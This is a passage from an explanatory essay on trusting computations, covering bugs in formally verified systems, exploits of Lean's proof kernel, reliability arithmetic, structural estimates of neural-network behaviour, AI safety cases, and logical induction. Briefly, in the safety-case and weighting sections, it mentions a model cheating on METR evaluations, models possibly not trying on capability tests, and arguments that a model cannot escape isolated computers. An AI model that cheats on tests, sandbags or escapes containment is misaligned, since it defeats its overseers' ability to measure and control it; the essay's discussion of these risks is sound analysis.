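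One of the 11 bugs came from code that Coq had generated from a proved function. If one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function called itself so many times that it ran out of memory and crashed the server. The proof covered which answer the function returns, but not how much memory it needs.

Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did. The researchers disabled that feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers disagreed that this was a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had set out to prove. The remaining three bugs were in the verification tools. One tool misread the output of another, so if the program that searches for proofs crashed, the tool reported success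 for any program, even one containing a contradiction. Another of the bugs, a set of incompatible files in the IronFleet package, caused such a crash.

| Where the bug lay | CompCert, in the study by Yang and colleagues | Three distributed systems, in the study by Fonseca and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proved code, on a property that the proof covers | 0 | 0 |
| Specification | 2 | 2 |
| Code or resources around the proved part | 6, plus crashes | 11 |
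| Verification tools | Not tested | 3 |

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used distributed systems without proofs. They found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. This supports the idea that proof prevented such bugs, though the researchers warn against comparing totals, since the unproved systems are larger, have many more users and do much more. A protocol proof that prevented all 12 would still have left about 98 per cent of the 555 bugs in the sample. Most of the rest were in data storage and management tools.

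Fonseca and colleagues attribute the success of proved code to redundancy. Proved code violates its specification only if the programmer makes a mistake and a fault in the proof process hides it. In unproved code, the programmer's mistake is enough. The unproved shim layer is therefore more exposed to programming mistakes than the proved protocol, even though the shim is simpler.

Newer cases fit this pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing a data-compression library that had been proved correct in Lean, another proof assistant. jmason.ie (2026) quotes the post's count of 105 million runs without a memory error in the library's own code. The tests found two bugs outside what the proofs covered, one of them in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. Symbolic Software (2026) claims to have found three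 bugs in the verified code of libcrux, a cryptographic library, two in the mathematical specification and one in a proof that the documentation described as complete. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with the library's developers at the time, so its account gives only one side. The alleged gap in the proof would differ from the other failures because users would have been relying on a proof that did not exist.

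### Bugs in the programs that check proofs

Users of a proof assistant have a reason to trust it. Only a small core, the kernel, has to be right, because it checks every finished proof no matter how someone found it. Kernels still have bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, but they think it highly unlikely that one of these would make CompCert wrong by accident. The developers would have to stumble on the bug without noticing anything odd, and the resulting false theorem would have to affect only rare programs, or tests would expose it. Donaldson, whose group has found bugs in verification tools by random testing, also isn't fully convinced that such bugs are dangerous in practice.

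That argument is about accidents, and it is weaker if whoever writes the proof is looking for anything the proof checker's kernel will accept. This matters more now that AI models write many proofs. Donaldson thinks models and proof checkers are an excellent match, because a model can propose thousands of wrong proofs and waste only time, as long as the checker works correctly. Proofs used to take a lot of work. The seL4 operating-system kernel has 8,700 lines of C and needed around 165,000 lines of proof, and re-verifying it after one feature was added took about a person-year. Donaldson found the models of late 2025 much better at this work. But he warns that a checker can't catch a mistake in the specification, so people have to be especially careful if a model writes both the specification and the proof.

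Two bugs that let Lean's kernel accept invalid proofs became public in July 2026. The release notes of Lean (2026) for 22 July describe the first, which let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, even a false one. Patrick Hulin found it with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's developers thought it added little danger, because people could already use such a program to cheat in cruder ways and the bug didn't affect the recommended checking procedure. Three days later, someone published what looked like a formal disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. Openwall (2026) reports that Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted it. Another programmer traced the false disproof to the second kernel bug, which could also get past the recommended procedure. Lean released a fix on 28 July.

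Nanoda and Lean's kernel had different bugs, but a single proof could exploit both. Two checkers with unrelated bugs protect well against honest mistakes, which are unlikely to trigger both bugs, but much less well against an author who can study the checkers and write a proof that exploits both. Demski's dishonest adviser poses the same problem for trust based on a track record.

### Combining a reason with a record

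The studies suggest that a proof makes it likely, but not certain, that a program has no faults. Software engineers call such a program "possibly perfect" and have worked out how to combine the belief that it is probably fault-free with test results. Strigini and Povyakalo analysed the idea in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), as did Littlewood and Rushby in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems…* (2012).

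Suppose the user gives her factoring program a 90 per cent chance of being perfect. If it isn't, it fails on each number with some probability *p*, about which she assumes nothing. It then passes 1,000 tests. Before the tests, the chance that it would pass all of them was 0.9 + 0.1(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, and the chance that it would pass them and then fail on the next number was 0.1p(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that it fails on the next number, now that it has passed:

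0.1p(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰)

If *p* is very small, the program will almost certainly get the next number right, and if *p* is large, it would almost certainly have failed a test already. The chance of an error on the next number is highest in between, when *p* is about one in 960. A program with that failure rate has a 35 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and the formula then puts the chance of an error on the next number at about 4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 25,000. Spreading the 10 per cent over several values of *p* can't raise that chance, because the result would be a weighted average of the results for each value.

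With the reason alone, the worst-case chance of failure on the next number is 10 per cent, since an imperfect program might fail every time. Laplace's rule, which uses only the tests, gives about one in 1,000. Combining the reason with the tests gives a worst-case chance 25 times lower than that, even though Laplace assumed that all failure rates were equally probable and this calculation assumes nothing about the failure rate of an imperfect program. If the user gave perfection no chance and still assumed nothing about *p*, the worst case would have no useful limit, however many tests the program had passed, because she could have started out convinced that *p* was high and put the successes down to luck.

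The reason helps even more over long periods. Under Laplace's rule, the program had only about a one in 1,000 chance of getting the next million numbers right. A user who starts out 90 per cent sure that the program is perfect must put that chance at 90 per cent or higher, since a perfect program never fails. Her reason also still applies if the inputs change. If she moves on to much larger numbers, the 1,000 tests may be no evidence of how the program handles them, and the chance of an error on the next number could again be as high as 10 per cent, but no higher, provided that the proof covered large numbers too.

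Littlewood and Rushby apply the idea to a safety system with two programs, either of which can shut down a plant. The first is an ordinary program that fails on one demand in 1,000, and the second is simple enough to have a 90 per cent chance of being perfect. The chance that both fail on the same demand is at most 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. Multiplying is safe here, unlike with two ordinary programs, because the result already allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect second program fails whenever the first does. The engineers still have to know both numbers, and if they are unsure of them, the same misunderstanding could make both estimates too optimistic.

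It is much harder to say where the 90 per cent comes from. One could estimate it from the record of earlier proved programs, of which the two studies covered four. Testers found no violation of a proved property in any of them, so Laplace's rule gives the next program a five in six chance of the same result. But they found bugs that made the running system crash or give wrong results in every system except IronFleet, which suggests a one in three chance that a whole system will show no such bugs. After 1,000 successes, the worst-case chance of failure on the next use is about 7 × 10⁻⁵ with the first figure and 5 × 10⁻⁴ with the second. Four programs are far too few for a serious estimate, and these figures are also optimistic because they count every program in which testers found no bug as perfect.

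So the probability that a reason is good depends partly on the track record of similar reasons. An engineer can raise it in a particular case, for example by having someone else test the specification or by reducing the amount of unproved code. IronFleet had the least unproved code of the three distributed systems. But nobody has a formula for calculating the probability from such precautions, and the final result depends heavily on the number she picks.

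### Estimating what a neural network will do

Nobody has a comparable proof for the large neural networks behind current AI models, partly because nobody can specify what a good answer to an arbitrary question is. The computation itself is completely known. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple function. Donaldson is working on a project to verify the software that runs language models. That software has a clear specification, because the network's next output is an exact mathematical function of its stored numbers and the preceding text. A proof would show that the software computes this function correctly, but not that the function gives true or safe answers.

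The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, is looking for arguments that are weaker than proofs but still based on a network's structure. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the approach in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). To estimate a quantity that is too hard to calculate, one assumes that its parts are unrelated, then corrects the estimate whenever someone points out a connection. Number theorists have long reasoned like this about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. If the primality of *n* and of *n* + 2 were unrelated, the prime number theorem would imply about 6,250 such pairs below a million. But they are related. For example, *n* + 2 is odd whenever *n* is. Correcting for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and so on raises the estimate to about 8,250, and the true number is 8,169. This argument is not a proof, and mathematicians still can't prove that there are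 infinitely many twin primes.

The same reasoning works on a network. Suppose two units each receive a random number from a standard bell curve and output it if it is positive and zero otherwise, and a third unit subtracts one output from the other. Someone who looked at the units separately would estimate that the difference exceeds 1 about 11 per cent of the time, which is right if the two inputs are unrelated. If they then noticed that both units receive the same number, they would correct the estimate to zero, because the difference is always zero. One can do this for a whole network by working through it layer by layer, tracking the likely range of each unit's output and the most important connections between units.

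The obvious alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting how often the behaviour occurs. Sampling works equally well on any network and doesn't require understanding it. It is very hard to beat for common behaviour, since 10,000 runs will estimate a rate near 50 per cent to within about one percentage point. Rare behaviour takes far more runs, as the 3/*n* rule implies.

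In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how likely small language models were to produce particular outputs, some as rare as one in a billion, using far too few runs to see them by chance. One group of methods searched for inputs that make the rare output more likely, ran the model on those, and corrected for having chosen them. The other group fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the rare case. Both did better than plain sampling, but the methods that searched for inputs did best, and those are closer to a cleverly designed test than to an explanation of the network.

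In 2025 the centre made its goal more specific. It wanted estimates based on a network's structure to be at least as accurate as estimates from sampling that used the same computing time. This is easiest for very wide networks with random stored numbers. Each unit adds up many small, nearly unrelated terms, so its total closely follows a bell curve, and one calculation can replace many samples. Training creates the connections between units that make a network useful, and an estimate that misses an important connection can be badly wrong. In 2026 the centre published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks, as a challenge to other researchers because nobody had fully explained them. Each has fewer than 1,500 stored numbers, while large language models have billions.

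Sampling therefore remains the practical method for the models people use, with all the weaknesses of a track record. Unlike a proof, a structural estimate assumes that parts of the network are unrelated until someone finds a connection, so it could miss a connection that training had produced in a form that is hard to find. The estimate would be most convincing if it came with an account of how thoroughly people had searched for such connections.

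### What goes into a safety case

Engineers in the nuclear and other industries combine reasons and records in a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. In September 2026 OpenAI said that written safety cases should be required before frontier training runs continue. These runs produce models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones.

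Much of the evidence in such a case would be a record of results, such as how often the model failed at dangerous tasks, how often it tried to cheat, and how many attempted attacks the developer's monitoring caught. The reasons would connect those results to the conclusion. For example, a developer may argue that the model is harmless because it cannot do some dangerous task, and cite its failures in tests. The developer then needs grounds for believing that the model was trying and that the testers used it as skilfully as an attacker would. A developer may instead argue that the model could do harm but can't escape the isolated computers it runs on. That case rests more on how the isolation works. Engineers could even prove parts of the isolation correct, though the studies of proved software suggest they should then test where the proved parts meet the rest of the system.

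A track record is harder to use during a training run, because the model keeps changing and last week's tests were run on an earlier version of it. To justify continuing the run, a developer has to predict what the model will be like after more training, and that prediction needs a reason, such as a measured trend and grounds for expecting it to continue.

The calculation for possibly perfect programs gives a rough idea of how much such a safety case could establish. Suppose the case concludes that the chance of a disaster is one in a million, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its argument contains a serious mistake. Almost all of the risk then comes from the possible mistake, so the one-in-a-million figure hardly matters. A thousand tests without a failure would lower the worst-case chance of a disaster on the next use to one in 25,000, provided that the model behaves the same way in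 tests as in use. If the mistake is in the argument for that assumption, the tests don't reduce the risk, and the worst case stays at one in ten.

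## How can a reasoner learn which computations to trust?

The engineer who combined a proof with test results had to pick a starting probability, and her conclusion depended heavily on it. A user who can consult several programs may avoid part of this difficulty by relying on them all equally at first, then adjusting her reliance on each as its results come in. Computer scientists have rules for doing this, with a guarantee that holds even if later questions don't resemble earlier ones.

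### Weighting advisers by their results

Suppose the user has to answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions in turn, with advice from 100 programs, and learns the right answer after each one. She can do badly by always following the program with the best record so far. Suppose she has only two programs, one that always answers yes and one that always answers no, and the right answer is always the opposite of the current leader's. She would be wrong every time, although one of the two programs must be right at least half the time.

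It is safer to spread her reliance. Under the multiplicative-weights rule, every program starts with a weight of 1. For each question she picks a program at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows its answer. Afterwards she multiplies the weight of every program that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small number that sets how fast she reacts. For *N* programs and *T* questions, a good choice is η = √(8 ln N / T), and it guarantees that

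her expected errors ≤ errors of the best program + √((T/2) ln N).

The last term is called the regret bound, because it limits how much worse she does than if she had followed the best program from the start. For 100 programs and 10,000 questions, the bound is √(5,000 × 4.605), or about 152 errors, which is 1.5 per cent of the questions. Here η is about 0.06, so each error reduces a program's weight by about 6 per cent.

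The proof tracks the total weight of all the programs. *L\** is the number of errors the best program makes, and *L* is the user's expected number of errors. The total can't end below e^(−ηL\*), because the best program alone still has that much weight. But the total shrinks whenever programs with a lot of weight are wrong, which is when the user is likely to be wrong too. It therefore ends no higher than N·e^(−ηL + η²T/8), by a standard inequality. Combining the two limits and taking logarithms gives L ≤ L\* + (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The term (ln N)/η allows for extra errors from reacting too slowly, and ηT/8 allows for extra errors from overreacting. With the recommended η, each term is about 76 errors.

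This holds for any sequence of questions and answers, as long as nobody sets the right answer after seeing which program she picked. It therefore needs much weaker assumptions than the 3/*n* rule. But while the 3/*n* rule limits how often a program fails, the regret bound only limits how many more errors the user should expect to make than the best program available. If that program is wrong on 4,000 questions, she may expect to be wrong on 4,152. The bound also needs a right answer for every question. Like a failure rate, it counts every error equally, so it gives no protection against Demski's dishonest adviser.

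### Can track records justify induction?

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has used results of this kind to answer Hume, who asked what entitles us to expect the future to resemble the past. Pitts (2023) explains in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction* that Schurz builds on an argument Hans Reichenbach published in 1938. Reichenbach conceded that no method of prediction is certain to work. But he argued that if some other method worked, such as consulting a clairvoyant, induction would lead us to it, because we could compare her forecasts with what happened. His argument applied only to the long run, so it did not rule out fortune-telling outperforming science for the next million years. In that case, it is hard to see why anyone should trust science now.

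Schurz closes most of this gap. His meta-inductor, a reasoner who applies induction to the track records of methods, performs nearly as well as the best available method at every stage. This is true in any possible world, including worlds with real clairvoyants, so the argument doesn't assume that nature is uniform. Schurz then adds the empirical premise that ordinary scientific induction has had the best record so far. It follows that we should favour science.

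Pitts is inclined to accept that meta-induction is optimal, but he objects to the added premise. Hardly anyone rejects induction altogether. The serious rival is someone who relies on it nearly all the time but occasionally follows a prophet, usually in the belief that the prophet's record is excellent. In the Book of Numbers, for example, most of the Israelites think the fortified cities of Canaan are too strong to attack, and God rebukes them for ignoring the signs he has already given them. Pitts reads the rebuke as an appeal to a track record.

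Almost everything we know about the past comes from testimony, and some of it reports miracles. A historian who rejects those reports because miracles conflict with the usual course of nature is already using induction to compile the record that was supposed to justify induction. Schurz has since proposed criteria for accepting testimony, but Pitts doubts that they remove the need for personal judgement.

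Under weighting rules, a more accurate adviser also gains weight slowly if she rarely disagrees with the others. Suppose a clairvoyant gives the same answers as science on all but three of 10,000 questions and is right on those three. With η at 0.06, she ends up with only 20 per cent more weight than science.

Disputes about past results are less of a problem for a factoring program, since anyone can multiply its factors again, but they do arise for AI models. For example, METR had to decide whether to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as failure, and a weighting rule could not have settled which record to use.

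### When every hypothesis is false

Bayes's rule is also a way of weighting advisers. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened. This can fail badly when none of the hypotheses is true. In an example of Demski's, a Bayesian considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that its chance of heads is two-thirds or that it is one-third. If she starts at even odds, then after *h* heads and *t* tails the odds in favour of two-thirds are 2^(h−t).

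With a fair coin, the difference *h* − *t* tends to grow like the square root of the number of flips. After 10,000 flips, the chance that one side is ahead by 67 or more is about even, and if it is, the Bayesian favours a false hypothesis by more than 10²⁰ to 1. She will later become just as sure of the other hypothesis, because her odds never stop swinging.

If we score her by the logarithm of the probability she gave to each outcome, she still never falls more than ln 2, or about 0.69, behind the better hypothesis. But both hypotheses are poor, and Bayes's rule shifts her beliefs after each flip as much as it would if one of them had to be true. Multiplicative weights make smaller adjustments. If we apply them to the same two hypotheses, penalise errors by the squared difference, and forecast the weighted average, then after 10,000 flips the forecast has about an even chance of lying between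 0.46 and 0.54, close to the true one-half.

That works only because the truth happens to lie midway between the two hypotheses. If the coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, no fixed mixture of the hypotheses would reveal the pattern. A reasoner who wants to find patterns she hasn't thought of needs a much larger pool of advisers.

The Bayesian's swings also cost her money if she has to act on them. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the coin favours heads, and she will buy or sell tickets at a price that matches her current probability of that. A trader can buy a ticket from her below 20 cents, wait until she changes her mind, and sell it back above 80 cents. He gains at least 60 cents each time and can repeat this as often as he likes.

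### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) bases a theory of computational uncertainty on the idea that no such trader should succeed. It describes a hypothetical market that publishes a price for every claim in a formal language and updates the prices daily. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 0.75.

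A separate program, the deductive process, settles claims by adding proved theorems to a list. For instance, on day *n* it might add every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. The process is slow, and a good market should reach the right price for a claim long before the process settles it.

The traders are computer programs. Each day a trader produces an order that depends on the history of prices up to and including that day's. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its orders must also change smoothly with the prices. Smoothness is required because of claims such as "this claim's price today is below 50 cents". A share in this claim is worth $1 if the price is 40 cents, because the claim is then true, and nothing if the price is 60 cents. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling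 at 50 cents would therefore make a profit at any price. If its orders have to change smoothly, it does nothing at some price near 50 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems listed so far and the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if, across these valuations, its losses stay within some fixed limit but its gains grow without limit. For example, suppose the market prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader's possible loss stops growing once the theorem is listed, and from then on the trader gains 50 cents a day.

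A trader can also profit from claims that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the axioms prove that *A* or *B* is true, but prove neither individually. If *A* costs 20 cents and *B* costs 30, a trader can pay 50 cents for a pair worth at least $1.

The logical induction criterion requires only that no efficient trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is called a logical inductor. Bayesians traditionally defend the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. But only a reasoner who already knows every logical truth can avoid all such bets. The logical induction criterion is weaker because it allows the reasoner to lose some money, and to lose to traders that need too much computing time.

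### How the prices are set

A market with two traders shows the main idea. Its ten claims are that 305 is prime, that 307 is prime, and so on through the odd numbers to 323. One trader uses the prime number theorem and values every claim at 17 cents. The other also takes into account that the numbers are odd and values every claim at 35 cents. Each trader buys one share of a claim for every 10 cents the price is below its valuation, and sells at the same rate when the price is above it.

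The right price is the one at which the orders cancel. Here it is 26 cents, where the odd-number trader buys 0.9 of a share in each claim and the other trader sells 0.9. Four of the ten numbers are prime (307, 311, 313 and 317). The odd-number trader paid $2.34 for shares that are worth $3.60, so it gains $1.26 and the other trader loses the same amount. If they began with $10 each and always trade in proportion to their money, the price for the next batch of odd numbers will start at about 27 cents and keep moving towards 35 cents as long as the odd-number trader keeps winning.

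Now suppose a third trader had been in the market from the start and had checked each number for factors of 3 and 5. It values 305, 309, 315 and 321 at zero and the other six at 65 cents. The orders now cancel at 17 cents for the four multiples and 39 cents for the rest. The third trader gains $5.52, while the odd-number trader loses $1.89, although its estimates are the same as before. A trader earns money only when its estimates are better than the current price, so it can't profit from knowledge that the price already reflects.

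The full algorithm applies the same method to all efficient traders. It lists them and considers more of them each day. It reduces their orders so that each trader can lose only a limited amount, with smaller limits further down the list, and combines the orders into those of one large trader. Then it searches for prices at which the large trader has no worthwhile trade. Such prices always exist because orders change smoothly with prices. If one trader on the list could make unlimited profits, the large trader would too, since the others can lose only a limited amount in total. But the algorithm chooses prices that keep the large trader from ever making a significant profit, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

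### What an inductor learns to rely on

Some trader can use any given efficient method of spotting a pattern, so the prices must eventually reflect the pattern or that trader would grow rich. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and running it on the *n*th input takes an enormous time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor will come to price "the *n*th output is 0, 1 or 2" close to $1 by day *n*, however long the program takes to run. Otherwise a trader could buy a share whenever the price was too low, wait for the program to finish, collect $1 and start again.

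"Logical Induction" compares the way an inductor learns to trust a source of claims to the way the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. This trust is based on a track record, and it extends to claims the inductor won't be able to check for a very long time. The theorem applies only if all of the source's claims are provable, so it doesn't cover a source that is right a thousand times and then wrong.

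When no efficient method can predict the answers, the inductor uses frequencies. If this is true of the late digits of π, it will assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given late digit is 7. The average of its probabilities also comes to match the frequency of true claims whenever an efficient program can work out each answer before the next prediction is due.

If the answers come later than that, even ideal prices can have a record that looks terrible. Suppose claims come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the claims in each group are either all true or all false, depending on whether some unpredictable digit of π is even. The right price for each claim is 50 cents. But the group of 1,000 makes up 90 per cent of all claims up to that point, so once it is settled, either at least 90 per cent of the claims have been true or at most 10 per cent have, rather than the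 half that the prices suggest.

An inductor can even learn to trust a set of axioms from experience. If its deductive process lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and those axioms are consistent, the inductor eventually becomes nearly certain each day that no proof within that day's length limit leads to a contradiction. This holds for any computable rule for setting the limit, however fast the limit grows. A program that assumed every theory to be consistent until it was refuted would also trust Peano arithmetic, but it would trust an inconsistent theory too until the refutation appeared. When an efficient program can list a series of inconsistent theories, the inductor learns to distrust them early, even if the shortest contradictions are very long.

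### Trusting its own later prices

An inductor can also price claims about its own future prices, because those are the outputs of a known program. Take a claim *X*, a later day *m* and a number *p*. Let *H* be the claim that the price of *X* on day *m* will exceed *p*. Write Vₙ for the value that the inductor gives something on day *n*. The self-trust theorem is then

Vₙ(X and H) ≳ p × Vₙ(H).

The sign ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right only by an amount that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. *X* is the *n*th claim on a list that an efficient program can write out. In the exact version, *H* is a number that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the later price passes *p*, for the same reason that orders must be smooth. Dividing both sides by Vₙ(H) shows that the inductor's current price for *X*, conditional on its later price exceeding *p*, is roughly *p* or more. This is an approximate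 form of the condition Dorst calls Trust, with the inductor's later prices as the expert.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose *p* is 0.7 and a share in *H* costs 50 cents. A share in "X and H" should then cost at least 35 cents, but suppose it costs only 30. A trader can buy one share in "X and H" for 30 cents and sell 0.7 of a share in *H* for 35 cents, for a gain of 5 cents. If the price of *X* on day *m* is 70 cents or less, *H* is false, both kinds of share are worthless, and the trader keeps the 5 cents.

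If the price is above 70 cents, *H* is true and the trader owes 70 cents on what it sold. But its share in "X and H" is now worth as much as a share in *X*, so it can sell a share in *X* for more than 70 cents and pay what it owes. It again keeps its 5 cents, whether *X* is true or false. If the inductor kept making this mistake, the trader could make unlimited profits.

This trust is based partly on experience and partly on a reason. The inductor learns to value its later prices because traders would otherwise profit at its expense, not because it contains an argument that those prices will be better. But this isn't a track record in the usual sense, because the trader profits by reselling, which doesn't require finding out whether *X* is true. A mathematician who has read the proof has a reason to expect any logical inductor to trust itself in this way, even without having watched one run.

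The theorem alone doesn't show that the later prices deserve the trust. An inductor whose price for *X* never changed would satisfy the inequality, since its later price would equal its present one. Other theorems show that prices move towards the truth for claims that the deductive process eventually settles, but there is no comparable guarantee for claims it never settles.

Demski also points out that the inductor trusts itself as a mathematical object, but need not trust the number its computer displays tomorrow, because a cosmic ray could corrupt the calculation. The proofs about CompCert had the same limit.

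### Can one inductor trust another?

Demski argues that an inductor need not trust another that has been running for much longer. He thinks two inductors will eventually trust each other on questions where they get enough feedback, though he says this relies on an unpublished theorem. When a claim is undecidable, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute it, he sees no reason for one inductor to defer to another, however long the other has run.

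The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is undecidable from the usual axioms of set theory. An inductor's price for it must settle strictly between $0 and $1. If the price fell towards $0, a trader could buy one share when it dropped below 50 cents, another when it dropped below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would spend no more than $1 in total but could end up with any number of shares, each of which might still be worth $1. By the same argument in reverse, the price can't rise to $1.

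This leaves a wide range of possible values, so one inductor might settle at 30 cents and another at 80. The trading argument for self-trust does not extend to trust between inductors, because it depends on reselling shares at the later price, and a trader in one market can't sell at a price that exists only in another. This supports Demski's view about undecidable claims without relying on the unpublished theorem, but it shows only that one argument for mutual trust fails.

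So feedback matters much more for trusting another reasoner than for trusting oneself. On questions that nobody can check, the only guarantee is that an inductor will trust its own later prices, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on a more capable adviser for answers to them.

### How much the guarantees are worth

Nearly all theorems about logical inductors describe what happens eventually, and none gives a useful estimate of when it will happen. One can set every price to zero on day 23, or scramble the prices for the first million days, and the market will still be a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days doesn't affect whether it meets the criterion. So a user who consults an inductor on a particular day has no assurance that its prices are sensible. The regret bound is much more modest, covering only a fixed list of advisers, but it gives a numerical limit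 on regret over 10,000 questions.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It has to simulate a growing list of traders and search for prices that satisfy all of them, so it needs much more computing time than the traders it has to withstand. It cannot decide which questions deserve more thought either. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is valuable because it shows that a single computable procedure can have all these properties. This was not obvious, because paradoxes arise when a reasoner has beliefs about its own beliefs.

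### Being right and being understood

An inductor rewards traders only for profit. It treats a trader that understands a subject the same as one that copies an unexplained source if both place the same orders. Demski thinks this leaves out something important about understanding. He imagines a master whose predictions are always right but who never explains them. We would have excellent grounds for believing the master, but we couldn't work out for ourselves what he would predict about anything new.

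Suppose the master then publishes his rules as a long list with no common theme. Anyone can now apply them, but if one rule were lost, nobody could reconstruct it from the others. Demski compares real understanding to knowing a theorem's proof instead of having read the theorem in a textbook. Real understanding requires a model definite enough for anyone to calculate its predictions, and some knowledge of why the model has to be the way it is. A trained neural network meets the first requirement, because its stored numbers fix its output exactly. It does much worse on the second, because another engineer who followed the same principles would usually end up with different numbers.

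The difference matters most for evidence that people already have. In 1915, Einstein's general relativity explained why Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, a discrepancy astronomers had known about for more than 50 years. Physicists rightly counted this in the new theory's favour. In a logical inductor, a share in that long-established fact would already cost about $1, so a new trader using Einstein's theory could earn nothing by explaining it. The trader would have to build a record from later predictions.

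Demski finds it hard to accept that old evidence should never count. A model that makes definite predictions can be tested fairly on old evidence, because anyone can calculate what it would have predicted, and its supporters can't adjust the answer afterwards. With the silent master, only predictions made in advance are a fair test. Someone who understands how a program works can therefore check that understanding against all the program's past results, while someone with a new adviser has to wait for new questions. But the old results are weaker evidence if people tried many explanations until one fitted.

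## When is longer thought a reason for trust?

A person who puts off a decision to think for another hour plans to rely on the judgment she will have then, which has no track record on the question yet. She may still expect to decide better after thinking, and decision theorists have worked out when that expectation is justified.

### Why free information is worth having

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person should never expect to do worse by getting free information before deciding. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a proof in unpublished notes in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in Hosiasson's 1931 paper.

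Suppose the user can accept or decline a bet that pays her $1 if a claim *X* is true and costs her $1 if it is false. She gives *X* a probability of 0.5, so accepting is worth nothing on average. She expects an hour's thought to move her probability to 0.9 or to 0.1, with equal chances. If she takes those later probabilities at face value, accepting is worth 80 cents when she ends at 0.9 and loses 80 cents when she ends at 0.1. Each happens half the time, so each contributes half that amount to her expected winnings:

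| Action | If she ends at 0.9 | If she ends at 0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | +40 cents | −40 cents | 0 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she decides now, she has to pick one row, and the best total is zero. If she thinks first, she can pick the better entry in each column, accepting at 0.9 and declining at 0.1, for a total of 40 cents. Good's proof is simply that picking the best entry in every column can never give less than picking a single row. Thinking first gives more unless one action is best whatever she learns. So the hour of thought is worth 40 cents to her, and she should take it if her time costs less than that.

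### What the theorem assumes about the later self

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms describes the proof's assumptions. One is that getting the information doesn't change what the person wants to know about. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The person must also be certain that she will respond rationally, by drawing the right conclusion and then choosing the best action. A prisoner can't be certain of that if his captor is about to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. Neither can a compulsive loser who reasons well and then picks the worst option.

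The theorem also depends on how one values actions. It fails in evidential decision theory, which values an action partly by what it is evidence of. In Newcomb's problem, an experimenter has put $1 million in an opaque box only if she predicted that the player would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000. Skyrms supposes that she offers the player a free look inside. An evidential decision theorist would refuse, because he knows that after looking he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and that would be evidence that the opaque box was empty. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that Good's theorem may be false more generally. Instead of "look before you leap", they advise making one's act depend on the answer to a question.

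The assumption about responding rationally matters most for someone deciding whether to think longer. Suppose that when an hour's thought brings the user to 0.9, the claim is true only 30 per cent of the time. She will then accept a bet that loses 40 cents on average. She reaches 0.9 half the time, so thinking costs her an average of 20 cents. She can't detect this from the average of her later probabilities, which is 0.5, the same as where she started.

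Her thinking does contain information. Half of all these claims are true, so 70 per cent of those that end at 0.1 must be true. If she could commit now to accepting at 0.1 and declining at 0.9, the hour would be worth 20 cents. Thinking does harm only because she will choose after the hour is over, when she will believe her conclusions.

Good's theorem was about evidence from outside, but Skyrms extends it to pure thought. The first step was to drop the assumption that a person learns something for certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had pointed out that a glimpse of something may make a claim more probable without settling it, and Paul Graves showed that the theorem still holds in such cases. Skyrms then leaves open what changes the person's beliefs, which could be an observation or a solution occurring to her. He requires only that her present probability for a claim, on the supposition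 that her later probability for it will fall in some range, falls in the same range.

This means endorsing her later self, but for ranges instead of single values. So if she already endorses her later thinking, she has a reason to think longer, but the theorem doesn't establish whether she should endorse it.

### Must she endorse her own future opinions?

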